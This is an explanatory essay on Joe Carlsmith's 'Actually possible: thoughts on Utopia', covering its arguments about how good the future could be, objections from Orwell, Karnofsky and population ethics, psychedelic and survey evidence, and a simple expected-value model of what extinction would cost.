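# Joe Carlsmith's "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia" and the stakes of AI

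## What the essay says

Joe Carlsmith's *Actually possible* (2021), subtitled "thoughts on Utopia", is a philosophical essay about how good the future could be. He posted it on his blog, Hands and Cities, and on 18 January 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to use evidence and reason to do as much good as they can. The writing is personal and more lyrical than a journal article, and it has no numbered premises. Carlsmith is a philosopher who was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation in San Francisco. In November 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

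Carlsmith thinks that humanity and its descendants could build Utopia, given enough patience and wisdom. He takes the word from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and uses it to mean a profoundly good future, which need not be perfect or finished. He thinks Utopia is possible in the way that laptops were possible before anyone had invented them. He qualifies this with "modulo certain exotic scenarios", but doesn't say which scenarios he means.

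Carlsmith expects people to miss how much better life could become. He thinks many accept in principle that it could be very good, but then picture the present with its worst problems fixed. In his view, going from that world to the best possible one would be more like waking up than like swapping a mediocre job for a beach holiday. He doesn't measure the gap, but argues for it by extrapolating from the best moments of people's lives.

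Many readers of the forum already held some version of longtermism, roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) point out in *Essays on Longtermism* that calls to think ahead about climate change or poverty usually concern the next few decades or the next century, while longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years away. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017. In *'Longtermism'*, MacAskill (2019) recalled that Carlsmith and another philosopher, Toby Ord, had started the discussions about what to call the idea.

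People with this outlook worry above all about existential risks, which Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined as those that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would do that, as would a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a slide into a bad world with no way out. How much such a loss matters depends on what the potential was worth, which is the question Carlsmith's essay takes up. Carlsmith knew Ord's book well, having worked on it as a research assistant in 2017 and 2018.

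The value of a long future depends on how much life it holds and how good that life is. Carlsmith writes about the quality of that life and refers readers to chapter 8 of Ord's *The Precipice* for the quantity. In the book's opening pages, Ord writes that the Earth could remain habitable for hundreds of millions more years, and that a civilisation that learned to spread among the stars could have trillions. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, Ord's chapter also discusses quality, alongside duration and scale.

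### Concrete and sublime utopias

Carlsmith sorts pictures of a very good future into concrete and sublime ones. A concrete utopia comes in specific, human-sized detail. Most literary utopias are of this kind, and so is the plan of a friend of his who hopes to spend the distant future sitting on a giant pile of pizza, playing video games. (Carlsmith thinks the friend is partly joking.)

Carlsmith mostly doesn't find concrete utopias unpleasant, though that is the usual complaint about them. He remarks that Omelas, the happy city in a story by Ursula Le Guin, sounds quite nice without the child whose misery its happiness depends on. His objection is that concrete utopias are too small. As far as he can tell, literary ones show people much like us living under somewhat different arrangements, such as common property or freer sexual customs. When people imagine a private utopia, they tend to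 keep their present life, remove the problems and add a favourite style of décor.

Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Bostrom to show what is wrong with this. Suppose the great apes had debated whether to evolve into humans, and had listed having a lot of bananas as a point in favour. They would have been right about the bananas, but would have missed music, mathematics, friendship by letter and almost everything else that makes a human life different from an ape's. Every concrete prediction gets details wrong, but Carlsmith's point is that the apes would have made a different type of mistake, which is to misjudge the scale of the change.

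The comparison works because humans have capacities that apes lack, and Carlsmith acknowledges that his worry depends on this. He expects that people could eventually enhance their own minds a great deal, and he thinks there is a very strong case for doing so with extreme caution. He concedes that concrete pictures have a better chance of capturing what is available if human biology and cognition stay as they are. A reader who thinks that large changes to the human mind are impossible, or would be a loss, therefore has a reason not to follow the argument further. Carlsmith recognizes that some people would refuse to call a future of altered minds a utopia. He says he disagrees but doesn't argue the point, which is a pity because much of the claim about size depends on it.

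A sublime utopia is one that people picture as exceeding what they can now understand. Carlsmith contrasts it with a concrete utopia by describing two pictures of heaven. In the concrete one, angels sing hymns and you see your family again. In the sublime one, you enter eternal union with God in perfect love, which no finite mind can grasp. Someone who dislikes hymns can object to the concrete heaven but has no such objection to the sublime one. The sublime heaven is also hard to look forward to, though, because so little of what people care about is left in it. Carlsmith writes that "Incomprehensibility drains content," and the same problem makes hell as "separation from God" less frightening to people than hell as torture.

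Carlsmith prefers the sublime picture anyway. In a 2021 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Utopia on earth and morality without guilt*, he said people should be more conscious of how radically different the best world could be, but repeated that a picture can become so sublime that it no longer appeals to anyone. To keep some content in the picture, he starts from the best experiences people have had and extrapolates. He was still defending the sublime picture in a 2023 Foresight Institute interview, *Infinite Ethics and the Sublime Utopia*.

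### Why descriptions of utopia put people off

Carlsmith quotes George Orwell's complaint that all efforts to describe permanent happiness have failed. Orwell made it in a Christmas essay for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*, published under the name John Freeman (1943). If a wonderful future is possible, it seems odd that nobody can describe one that people want to live in. Orwell found the Cratchits, the poor family in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, convincingly happy because they have enough to eat for once and because Christmas comes only once a year. H. G. Wells imagined a world without war, dirt or disease, but Orwell doubted that anyone wanted to live in it. He compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness means not having toothache.

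Orwell thought that people often have to aim at things they can see only dimly, and that trying to foresee the details just confuses matters. So he did not oppose hoping for a better world, and his view is close to Carlsmith's own advice.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, gave a fuller explanation later in 2021. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, he argued that utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because they lack conflict, from which people get much of their satisfaction, friendships and even jokes. They sound homogeneous because a writer who describes daily life in detail has to pick one way of living, which will appeal to only a fraction of people and starts to feel totalitarian when everyone lives that way. They sound alien because people value many things in the real world that they can't name, so any invented world seems to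 be missing something.

Karnofsky also collected the most appealing utopias he could find in print, wrote some himself, and asked several hundred people to rate them on a 5-point scale. None reached an average of 4. The best-scoring one was built around the freedom to do what you like so long as you don't interfere with anyone else. It also promised everyone wealth, strong friendships and a feeling of fulfilment, so it's hard to know how much of its score was due to freedom. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because his respondents leaned heavily to the political left. The utopia he had built around government did very badly.

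In a follow-up, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that people rated single features much higher than whole worlds, giving averages of 4.5 or more to statements such as "no one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict". He takes this as a sign that the difficulty lies in describing a whole society, and that it may still be possible to build a good one. That may be right, but the features he quotes all describe the absence of a present problem, such as hunger, violence or discrimination. Agreement that these problems should be fixed is very little evidence of whether people would welcome anything beyond that, which is the part Carlsmith cares about most.

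A vaguer description avoids some of these problems because readers can fill in whatever they like, but Karnofsky found that such descriptions are hard to picture and move nobody. Carlsmith reaches nearly the same dilemma from the opposite direction. Karnofsky's examples of vague descriptions include Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which Carlsmith considers the best depiction of a sublime utopia he has come across.

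Carlsmith answers this whole line of objection in one sentence of the essay, saying that whether people can now imagine a perfect society is very little evidence about how good a society could be. He expanded on this in the Clearer Thinking interview by returning to the example of the apes. If they argued about whether unlimited bananas would get boring or make them lazy, their conclusion would have no bearing on what human life is like. He added that writers often use utopias and dystopias to comment on the politics of their own day, which may partly explain why the utopias are unappealing. The host, Spencer Greenberg, suggested more simply that fiction writers prefer dystopias because stories need conflict.

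I think the natural way to test this reply is to apply the usual rule about evidence. Failure to describe a good world is evidence that one is impossible only to the extent that the failure would be less likely if such a world were possible than if it were not.

Because writers have human brains and human experience, they would be about equally likely to fail to depict a far better life whether or not one was possible. Their failures should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of the odds, and Carlsmith is right to reject the inference from "nobody can describe it" to "it can't exist". Karnofsky adds that much of modern life would have horrified people 300 years ago, but that someone who lived through the changes one at a time might have been fine with them.

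However, if bad descriptions of Utopia are no evidence against it, then attractive ones are no evidence for it, and the positive case needs other support. The approval of future people can't settle the matter either, since the citizens of *Brave New World* are also delighted with their world.

It also leaves part of Orwell's complaint unanswered. Orwell suspected that people may be unable even to imagine happiness except as relief from effort or pain. If happiness itself, and not just our ability to imagine it, depends on such relief, then a world without hardship would contain less joy than its builders hoped, however well they planned it. This is a claim about how human minds work, and the apes' ignorance has no bearing on it. Carlsmith could answer that many of the best moments in life aren't relief from anything, or that enhanced minds might not need the contrast. The second answer raises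 again the question he set aside, whether people today have reason to want a future of altered minds.

### "Rapture of the nerds"

Some people dismiss this vision of utopia as religion for the technically minded, or "rapture of the nerds". The idea of incomprehensible joy in a world to come does sound like heaven, and Carlsmith's imagery of oceans and suns adds to the resemblance.

Carlsmith answers that the claim needs no special metaphysics. Whatever happens in brains and bodies during people's best experiences is a physical process, and he sees no reason to think that physical things can't go further in the same direction. Utopia, if anyone builds it, would be a particular physical place, with frictions and conflicts, some way of sharing out resources, and limits on what anyone could do. He doesn't promise that it would be perfect or last forever. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he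 described a heaven that consists of an endless journey deeper into something good. He found the idea compelling but said that Utopia could not offer it, because the journey there might be long but would end.

This answers the charge of believing in the supernatural. It also somewhat weakens Orwell's line about permanent happiness, because Carlsmith doesn't promise any. It doesn't settle whether this kind of hope warps people's judgement. Carlsmith grants that believers in Utopia can go wrong in some of the ways religious believers do, and he discusses the violence of past utopian movements. But he doesn't reject the comparison with religion. Hope, wonder and humility seem to him fitting attitudes towards a future that good, and he thinks religious traditions have had the most practice at pointing to something beyond present human limits.

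Carlsmith mentions AI in a single remark, while discussing why concrete utopias are too small. He describes an outlook he calls the "vastness of mind-space aesthetic". Astronomers found that the universe is far larger than it looks from the ground, and he suggests that the range of possible minds may be too. He thinks this outlook underlies many worries about AI. People who share it think the gap between an advanced AI and a human is even larger than the gap between a human and an ant, rather than similar to the gap between the mathematician John von Neumann and Homer Simpson. Carlsmith then applies the same expansion of scale to how good a life could be.

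Carlsmith does not say that AI will build or prevent Utopia, and he says explicitly that his argument doesn't require any technology to be imminent. He was nonetheless working on AI at the time. His list of publications dates his report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk to April 2021, three months after the essay.

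## From life's best moments to far better lives

To argue that Utopia would be far better than the present, Carlsmith starts with peak experiences, moments of joy, love, beauty or clarity that show people life can be much better than they had realised. He asks readers to notice which way their minds moved in such a moment, and then to imagine going much further in the same direction. He calls this "extrapolating the trajectory of life's best moments".

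Carlsmith becomes less sure as he extrapolates further. He thinks we basically have proof that life can be as good as the best experiences anyone has ever had. He thinks we also basically know, though without strict proof, that physics allows far better states. He is "inclined to think" that people who reached such states would recognise in them what they had been looking for all along.

### Where the method comes from

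Carlsmith takes the method from Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a short piece of fiction in which an inhabitant of a possible future asks present-day humans to bring that future about. The letter-writer asks the reader to remember a moment of bliss, perhaps in love, in conversation or in prayer, and describes how the "soot" of ordinary life settles over it within the hour. That moment, the letter-writer says, was only a glimmer of life in Utopia. In a 2010 text of the letter, which the blog Qualia Computing reprints in *"Letter from Utopia" and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, the distance from the base to the summit of human life is eight kilometres and the climb to Utopia is a million light years, about a billion billion times as far. Bostrom gives no support for this figure in the letter, and doesn't need to, because the letter is fiction.

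Carlsmith turns the appeal into an argument. The 2008 version of the letter says that readers hold "the fading proof" of a higher life in their hands, and he separates what is proven from what is only very likely. He also draws on a wider range of experience. The letter gives pleasure a large role, and Utopia's inhabitants even sprinkle it in their tea, but Carlsmith doesn't single out any one dimension along which the best moments vary. He means the general experience of finding that something you care about can go much better than you had thought, which he thinks happens with relationships, communities and ways of understanding the world as well as with moods.

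### What a brief peak can prove

Life's best moments show that experiences that good are possible, because they have happened. But Carlsmith's claim is about how good *life* can be, and a life made of such moments would require more. The experiences would have to last, or come back often, without fading as people got used to them. They could not depend on contrast with duller hours. And people would still have to be able to look after themselves and each other while having them.

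Bostrom doesn't claim that humans as they are could live a whole life like its best moments. His letter-writer admits that people usually feel relieved when normality returns, because "we are not built for lasting bliss", and warns that all emotions have a function, so removing suffering carelessly may do harm. The letter proposes rebuilding the brain. That may work, but then life's best moments no longer prove that a whole life could be like them, because that depends on what other kinds of brain would make possible.

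Carlsmith says it doesn't matter how long peaks last, because he is using them only as evidence of what is possible. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg suggested multiplying the most beautiful sunset of your life by 100, in both intensity and frequency. Carlsmith hesitated, because a promise that you will feel like that all the time can make the idea less appealing. In response to the worry about boredom, Greenberg said that he drinks tea every day and doesn't get tired of it. That's a fair point against the idea that every pleasure fades, but tea is a small pleasure, and it isn't clear that ecstasy works the same way.

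Greenberg also described a study from Johannes Gutenberg University that suggests a more modest version of the claim. The researchers contacted people at random moments and asked whether they would want that moment in a playlist of experiences that would play forever after their death. About 70% of the time, they said no. A better life could be one with more moments worth keeping, and since ordinary people already have such moments, they could have more of them without new brains. Even if every moment qualified, though, people would have only a little over three times as many as they do now. That would be a huge improvement, but Carlsmith compares the gap between a repaired version of our world and the best possible one to that between a droplet and an ocean.

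### Measuring a peak

Trials of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, come close to measuring peak experiences. In *Mystical-type experiences occasioned by psilocybin mediate the attribution of personal meaning* (2008), Griffiths and colleagues followed up 36 adults who had never taken a hallucinogen before the trial. Each had received a high dose of psilocybin in one session and the stimulant methylphenidate in one or two others, without being told which drug they were taking. Fourteen months later, 58% ranked the psilocybin session among the five most personally meaningful experiences of their lives, and 67% among the five most spiritually significant.

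These volunteers were not typical, since all of them took part in religious or spiritual activities. According to *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, a later study of LSD, the staff who prepared them also said that the session could increase their awareness and insight. People who take psilocybin outside the laboratory are less likely to rank the experience so highly. In the survey *Naturalistic psilocybin use is associated with persisting improvements in mental health*, about 30% ranked it among their ten most meaningful experiences when asked two to four weeks later. That is half the volunteers' rate, even though the survey's test was easier to meet. About 15% ranked it among their ten most psychologically challenging experiences. The two groups can overlap, since an experience can be very meaningful without being pleasant or good.

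The 2008 trial offers some evidence on whether peak experiences can make a whole life better. Most of the 36 volunteers placed the session among the high points of their lives, and at the follow-up 64% said it had increased their well-being or life satisfaction. But Griffiths and colleagues also gave them standard tests of personality, mood, quality of life and spirituality over the course of the study, and only a scale of mystical experience showed a change from before the trial. With so few people, the tests could easily have missed a modest improvement.

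In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg suggested that psychedelics are an existence proof, since they produce extraordinary states in the brains people already have. Carlsmith agreed that they play this role for some people, but said that love, beauty, music, dance and connection with others are evidence enough, as are quieter moments that feel precious. He was wary of psychedelics because they make people ask whether the experience is authentic or whether they are "just sort of juicing" themselves.

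Some evidence supports the view that drugs aren't essential. In the survey *Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences in changing attitudes*, people rated how personally meaningful such an experience had been, from 1 to 8. The average was 7.2 among 933 people whose experience had involved no drug and 6.9 among 2,259 people who had taken a psychedelic. But near-death experiences are very different from everyday love or music, so this supports only part of what Carlsmith said.

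The everyday examples in his reply are easier to trust than the drug trials, but harder to extrapolate from. It's fairly clear what it would mean for a feeling to become stronger. But love and friendship are good partly because of who the other person is and what the two have been through together, and it's much less clear what it would mean to go a thousand times further in that direction.

### How much room physics leaves

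Carlsmith argues that life could go far beyond its present peaks, since small changes in brain chemistry already make a dramatic difference to experience. Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics align brain activity with context*, gave 19 milligrams of psilocybin to 62 adults who had never taken a psychedelic. Half of them ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives, on a scale from the top 50 to the top 5, even though they had spent part of it in an MRI scanner.

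Carlsmith also thinks the changes in brain structure and cell count from ants to mice to monkeys to humans are small compared with what is possible. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at a few hundred metres per second at most, about a millionth of the speed of light. Since none of these figures is close to a physical limit, Carlsmith expects that a long and careful exploration of other kinds of mind would find much better ones.

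The figures show that a more powerful brain is possible, but they don't show that its owner would have a better life. In Carlsmith's own example from chemistry, the volunteers in a psilocybin trial have about as many neurons after the dose as before it, so extra capacity isn't what made the experience so meaningful. Greater capacity also makes bad things possible along with good ones, since an animal that can plan decades ahead can dread something for decades.

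Bostrom makes the best case for a link between greater capacities and better lives when he tells people to thank their ears, rather than the lyre, for music. There may be other goods that nobody can enjoy yet because they require new capacities. If so, greater capacities give access to more kinds of good, but don't guarantee that a life will contain much of any of them.

A simpler argument than Carlsmith's is that evolution shaped brains for survival and reproduction, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had also reached the highest level of well-being that matter can support. This is a strong reason to expect that better states are possible, but we can't tell from it whether they would be twice as good or a million times as good.

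In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, dated nine days after Carlsmith's forum post, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that physics makes the value at stake in any decision finite. Nothing travels faster than light and the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so humanity can reach only a finite amount of matter. A cubic centimetre can store at most about 10⁶⁶ bits of information, and the Milky Way takes up about 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres, so it can hold no more than about 10¹³⁴ bits. That allows a vast but finite number of arrangements of the galaxy. For value to guide a choice, physical beings must be able to compare those arrangements, so they argue that value must be finite too.

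Sandberg and Manheim also conclude that value could go far beyond what humans now imagine, but much of the room they find is for quantity, meaning more matter and more beings, while Carlsmith is asking how good each life could be. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why alien civilisations might be lying dormant, had come closer to his question by raising, but not resolving, whether physics limits how much value a kilogram of matter could embody. A limit on information doesn't settle this, because information isn't valuable in itself.

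Their paper also helps clarify what "far better" could mean. A ranking shows which of two things someone prefers, but not by how much. If you swap one banana for two apples, it doesn't follow that a banana is twice as valuable to you as an apple. You can measure the difference by looking at choices between gambles. Someone who prefers a 1% chance of one outcome, and otherwise nothing, to the certainty of another values the first more than a hundred times as much as the second. The top-five results from the psilocybin trials are only rankings. They show that the sessions stood out in people's lives, but not by how much, which Carlsmith needs to know in order to extrapolate.

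### Would we recognise it?

Carlsmith expects Utopia to be very strange, but he thinks that people who lived in it and fully understood it would find there whatever had startled them in their first encounters with love or beauty. He compares this to remembering. This connection matters to his argument because it would make the result *our* Utopia, rather than a future that is good only for some other kind of creature.

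A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that people today would be able to recognise what is good about Utopia. Some works of art give humans a sense of revelation, the commenter argued, but a great ape would probably never have that experience, even if you showed it every artwork in existence.

This seems right about people today, and it follows from Carlsmith's own comparison with the apes. But he says only that we would recognise Utopia if we understood and experienced it, and the ape in the gallery does neither. A fairer comparison would be an ape that somehow gained human capacities and still remembered its old life. It might well hear in music something it used to feel while grooming a companion. Bostrom suggests the change could be as gradual as a baby's growth into an adult. Adults can see a connection between an infant's delight and their own, although no infant could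 have foreseen it.

So the claim still holds for someone looking back. But it offers little reassurance to someone deciding now whether to start, because a person could approve of every small step and still end up wanting things they would once have hated.

Carlsmith also suggests that some extremely good forms of consciousness may be completely unlike anything any creature has experienced. This is hard to reconcile with his method, because if nobody has had an experience even slightly like them, life's best moments are no evidence that they exist.

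### Whether human values are too small

Carlsmith asks readers for the best arguments that he is overselling Utopia. His own best guess at such an argument is that perhaps humans don't, or can't, value anything very different in depth and intensity from what they have now. He thinks that if he is wrong, it is probably "because our values are small", and not because the range of possible experience is small.

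Carlsmith spends only a few sentences on the possibility that people don't want much more intensity in their lives, but it may be the most serious objection to his argument. Someone offered a far more intense inner life might reply that they want their children to be well and their friends nearby, and that the added intensity wouldn't matter much to them. They may have understood the offer. The relief people feel when a peak experience ends could also be a sign that they don't want much more intensity.

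On the other hand, people often come out of a peak experience caring about something they had barely noticed before, so their values can stretch further than they expected. But this only shows that human values reach as far as the states humans have already been in, not how much further they go. Enhanced people might be able to value more, but whether that would count for us again depends on whether we would recognise their values as having grown out of ours.

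Some moral theories put a ceiling on value for reasons that don't depend on what people want. Carlsmith's worry doesn't require a hard ceiling, though. Human values could extend some way past the best moments so far and then gradually stop applying. Utopia would then still be much better than the present, but perhaps by far less than an ocean exceeds a droplet.

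## From a better future to the case for reducing existential risk

If Utopia would be far better than a repaired version of the present, then extinction would be a greater loss than people tend to suppose. How much greater depends on how likely humanity is to reach Utopia if it survives, and Carlsmith gives no figure for that. A small model with invented numbers shows how likelihood and quality combine.

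### How quality enters the stakes

Let N be the amount of life the future will hold if humanity survives. Give life in a repaired present a quality of 1 and life in Utopia a quality of 10. Let p be the chance that survivors reach Utopia, and suppose that otherwise they get the repaired present. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point then gains, on average,

0.01 × N × (10p + 1 − p).

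If p is 0.1, the bracket comes to 1.9, so preventing extinction is worth 1.9 times what it would be worth if Utopia were impossible. The factor is 1.9 rather than 10 because survivors reach Utopia only one time in ten.

Carlsmith's image of a droplet and an ocean suggests a much larger gap than 10 to 1. If Utopia has a quality of 1,000 and p stays the same, the multiplier is about 101, and nearly all the value of survival comes from the one-in-ten chance of Utopia. Someone who thinks human values leave limited room for improvement might choose a quality of 2, which gives a multiplier of 1.1.

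Raising p also adds value. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, then with the original numbers, raising p by one percentage point gains 0.9 × 0.01 × N × 9, or 0.081N. That is more than four times the 0.019N gained by reducing extinction risk by one point. A point of p may be much harder to gain than a point of survival, so this doesn't settle what people should work on. But anyone who uses the quality of Utopia to argue for survival has to accept it as an argument for improving the future too. Existential risk also includes permanent losses of potential that leave people alive. In the model, a humanity that survived with no chance of Utopia would lose 0.9N of its 1.9N expected value, or nearly half.

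The calculation so far assumes that every future in which people survive is good. If survivors instead have a 10% chance of ending up in a future as bad as Utopia is good, with a quality of −10, and that probability is taken from the repaired present, the bracket falls from 1.9 to 0.8. Survival is then worth less than if the repaired present were certain. If the chance of the terrible future is above about 17%, the total is negative, and by this arithmetic preventing extinction does harm. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the repaired present would still gain a great deal.

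In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant MacAskill's point that people rarely harm others for its own sake, but argue that harming is easier in practice than benefiting. Accidents are therefore more likely to hurt than to help, and people who pursue good things for themselves and their families tend to harm others along the way. They don't estimate how likely a future worse than nothing is, but their argument implies that good intentions aren't enough to rule one out.

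### Whether creating good lives matters

In the model, the absence of future lives counts as a loss, which many people deny. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On that view, bringing a happy person into existence does not in itself make the world better. Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the N lives that never began would not add to the loss, however good they would have been.

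Carlsmith rejects neutrality in a separate essay, using a thought experiment about a machine that creates people. A man named Wilbur can use it to see all of Carlsmith's life, good and bad, before deciding whether to spend a few unpleasant hours creating him or walk to a nice café. Carlsmith says that if Wilbur gave up the walk, he would thank Wilbur as he would someone who had saved his life, and would offer to pay him. Carlsmith then imagines using the machine himself and seeing the life of Michael, who would love being alive. Since Carlsmith would want Wilbur to create him, the golden rule gives him a reason to create Michael. He insists that this reason concerns Michael himself, rather than Michael as a container for extra goodness, but he doesn't say that he would wrong Michael by going for the walk.

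Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, sets out the reply with a similar case. You can press a button that, without making anyone worse off, creates Eve, who will have 60 years of happiness and no suffering. If you don't press it, Eve never exists, so you did nothing wrong from anyone's point of view. Pummer says there can be no "ghostly" complaints. A miserable person, by contrast, would exist and could object to having been created.

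A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised a related objection, that "better for" compares how someone fares in two outcomes, so there is nothing to compare when the person exists in only one of them. "Better for Joe" would then be incomplete, like "to the left of" with nothing after it. Carlsmith answers that existence can be *good* for someone without being *better* for them than the alternative, and that he feels grateful to be alive whatever the right analysis of these words is.

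This answer protects the gratitude, but gratitude may not be enough for the golden rule. Applying the rule means putting yourself in the other person's place, which you can't do if Michael never exists. Carlsmith judges the choice from the world where Michael lives and is glad of it, whereas in Pummer's case we judge it from the world where Eve doesn't exist and misses nothing. People will side with Carlsmith if they think a choice can be worth making for the sake of someone who would exist only if you made it. Others will think Michael's gladness is no reason to create him, because if he had never existed, he wouldn't have been there to lack anything.

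Carlsmith also mentions a more abstract argument, from the philosopher John Broome, that does not depend on gratitude. Suppose that creating a moderately happy person and creating a very happy person are each exactly as good as creating nobody. Then the two must be equally good, yet almost everyone would prefer to create the very happy person. *It's Good to Create Happy People* similarly argues that if pressing either of two buttons is neutral, pressing one shouldn't be better than pressing the other.

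Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, accepts that Broome's argument defeats the simple version of neutrality, but defends a restricted one. On this view, adding happy people is neutral only if no other available outcome would be better for those same people. So creating someone with a moderately happy life is not neutral if you could have given that person a very happy one. The restriction needs loosening before it has much bearing on Utopia, because history would probably have to go differently for humanity to get there, and then different people would be born. Roberts says this can be done in various ways.

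A defender of neutrality can therefore still want whoever lives in the future to live well, which is a reason to raise p. But on this view, extinction is a catastrophe mainly for the people alive at the time. Neutrality thus rejects Carlsmith's reason for thinking that extinction is so much worse because life in Utopia would be so good.

### Whether happiness can outweigh suffering

The philosopher Magnus Vinding also disputes the premise, in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*. MacAskill had written that any argument that it is bad to create a life of suffering would also be a good argument that it is good to create a flourishing one. Vinding replies that suffering is a problem for whoever suffers, but missing pleasure is a problem only if someone exists to be deprived of it. He also points to theories on which happiness is freedom from cravings and other disturbances.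 If one of these theories is true, untroubled contentment is at least as good as ecstasy, and people in a repaired present that made everyone content would already be as well off as anyone could be. That would undercut Carlsmith's claim about the size of the gap as well as his claim about extinction.

In *Suffering and happiness* (2020), Vinding compares giving a joy-inducing drug to someone who is already untroubled with giving an anaesthetic to a surgical patient. Even if the drug has no side effects and the joy is as intense as the pain, the anaesthetic seems far more important. The example is a persuasive case for relieving pain first, but someone can accept that and still think the joy is worth something.

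Vinding's harder question is whether any amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. A very large civilisation could contain trillions of people in constant agony even if nearly everyone in it flourished. Vinding calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". The formula above can't represent his worry, because it puts happiness and suffering on one scale and lets enough happiness cancel any amount of suffering. *Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival, 2024) begins with the same question, whether creating other things can counterbalance suffering at all.

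A commenter on Vinding's essay answered that people accept such trade-offs all the time in their own lives, for instance when they drive or go for a walk despite a small risk of terrible injury. Another commenter replied with the case of a man who loves extreme sports, has an accident, and in his agony wishes he had never been born. Months later the memory has faded and he takes up the sport again. His later choice doesn't show that the fun made up for the agony. Even if it did, he took the risk for himself, while the trillions in Vinding's example suffer so that others can flourish.

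This objection seems to challenge the case for survival more strongly than neutrality does, since it applies even if creating happy people is good. But it gives no reason to be indifferent to how the future goes. Someone who accepts it has a very strong reason to prevent futures that contain extreme suffering, and could welcome a Utopia without it.

### What people say when asked

Both sides of this debate appeal to intuition, but surveys show that these intuitions are not very stable. Vinding cites a 2022 study by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, in which participants on average considered a population better than none only if it had at least three happy people for each unhappy one. In a pilot version that asked 172 people about pressing a button to create a new world, the median was 100 to 1. One of the study's authors, replying to Vinding, warned against drawing strong inferences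 from any single survey because framing mattered so much.

That author also reported that intensity mattered little to participants. They required 72% of people to be in the best imaginable bliss to outweigh 28% in the worst imaginable suffering, and still required 62% in bliss when the suffering was extremely mild. Carlsmith's argument, however, is about enormous differences in intensity.

Even the popularity of neutrality is disputed. The economist Dean Spears reported in 2020 that nearly three-quarters of participants saw a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. *Reply to Spears's "The Asymmetry of Population Ethics"* argues that confounding factors invalidate his experiment.

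Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested directly whether a better future makes extinction seem worse. They surveyed 2,507 people in three samples, drawn from the British public, the American public and British students. Participants ranked three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the gap was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. Choosing the second gap meant judging extinction uniquely bad.

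Schubert and colleagues randomly assigned people to different versions. One replaced humans with zebras and another replaced death with sterilisation, both to make people focus less on the victims. A third reminded participants that survivors could have a long future. The Utopia version promised survivors a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows what share of the participants who had given the expected ranking judged extinction uniquely bad.

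| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

In the British sample, the reminder alone accounted for about half of the rise from 23% to 77%, and the promise of a wonderful future accounted for roughly the other half. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the share was already 86% in the control version and was 95% in the Utopia version.

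The Utopia version also differed from the others in ways that make the result harder to interpret. It told participants that survivors *would* reach the good future, which sets p to 1 in the model above. It also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the control version did not mention. And it mostly promised the removal of present problems, so the future it tested was closer to a greatly improved present than to Carlsmith's ocean. Most importantly, the experiment shows what changes people's judgments about extinction, but those changes could be mistaken. A defender of neutrality could say that the description led people into a common error.

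The main effect replicated in the paper's American and student samples. A later study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), asked people in the United States and China about extinction more generally, without repeating the three-outcome test. Between 66% and 70% of each sample called extinction bad. But when Americans ranked eight issues for society to work on, they placed preventing extinction sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

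Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. The median answer fell from 20% to 9.5% when people were first asked about a risk to a city of one million, but they gave extinction no more priority over other issues. A short course in expected-value reasoning, which the model above uses, didn't raise extinction's priority either. So even if a vivid picture of Utopia makes extinction seem worse, it may not change what people want governments to do about it.

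### Surviving in order to become wiser

Carlsmith has a second reason to care about the long-term future, which relies less on the value of happy lives. He explained it in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). He contrasts what he calls welfare longtermism, which focuses on how well the finite number of people our actions could ever affect will live, with wisdom longtermism, which aims at a civilisation that understands its situation far better than we do and has the power to act on what it learns.

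Carlsmith came to this view through problems that he thinks nobody today can solve, such as how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. Our descendants may be much better placed to solve them, so he would rather help them reach that position than commit humanity to an answer now. The dispute over whether creating happy people is good or merely neutral looks like the same kind of problem. Someone who can't settle it has a reason to keep alive a civilisation that might. Extinction is irreversible, but a surviving civilisation could still choose not to create new happy lives if it concluded that they don't matter.

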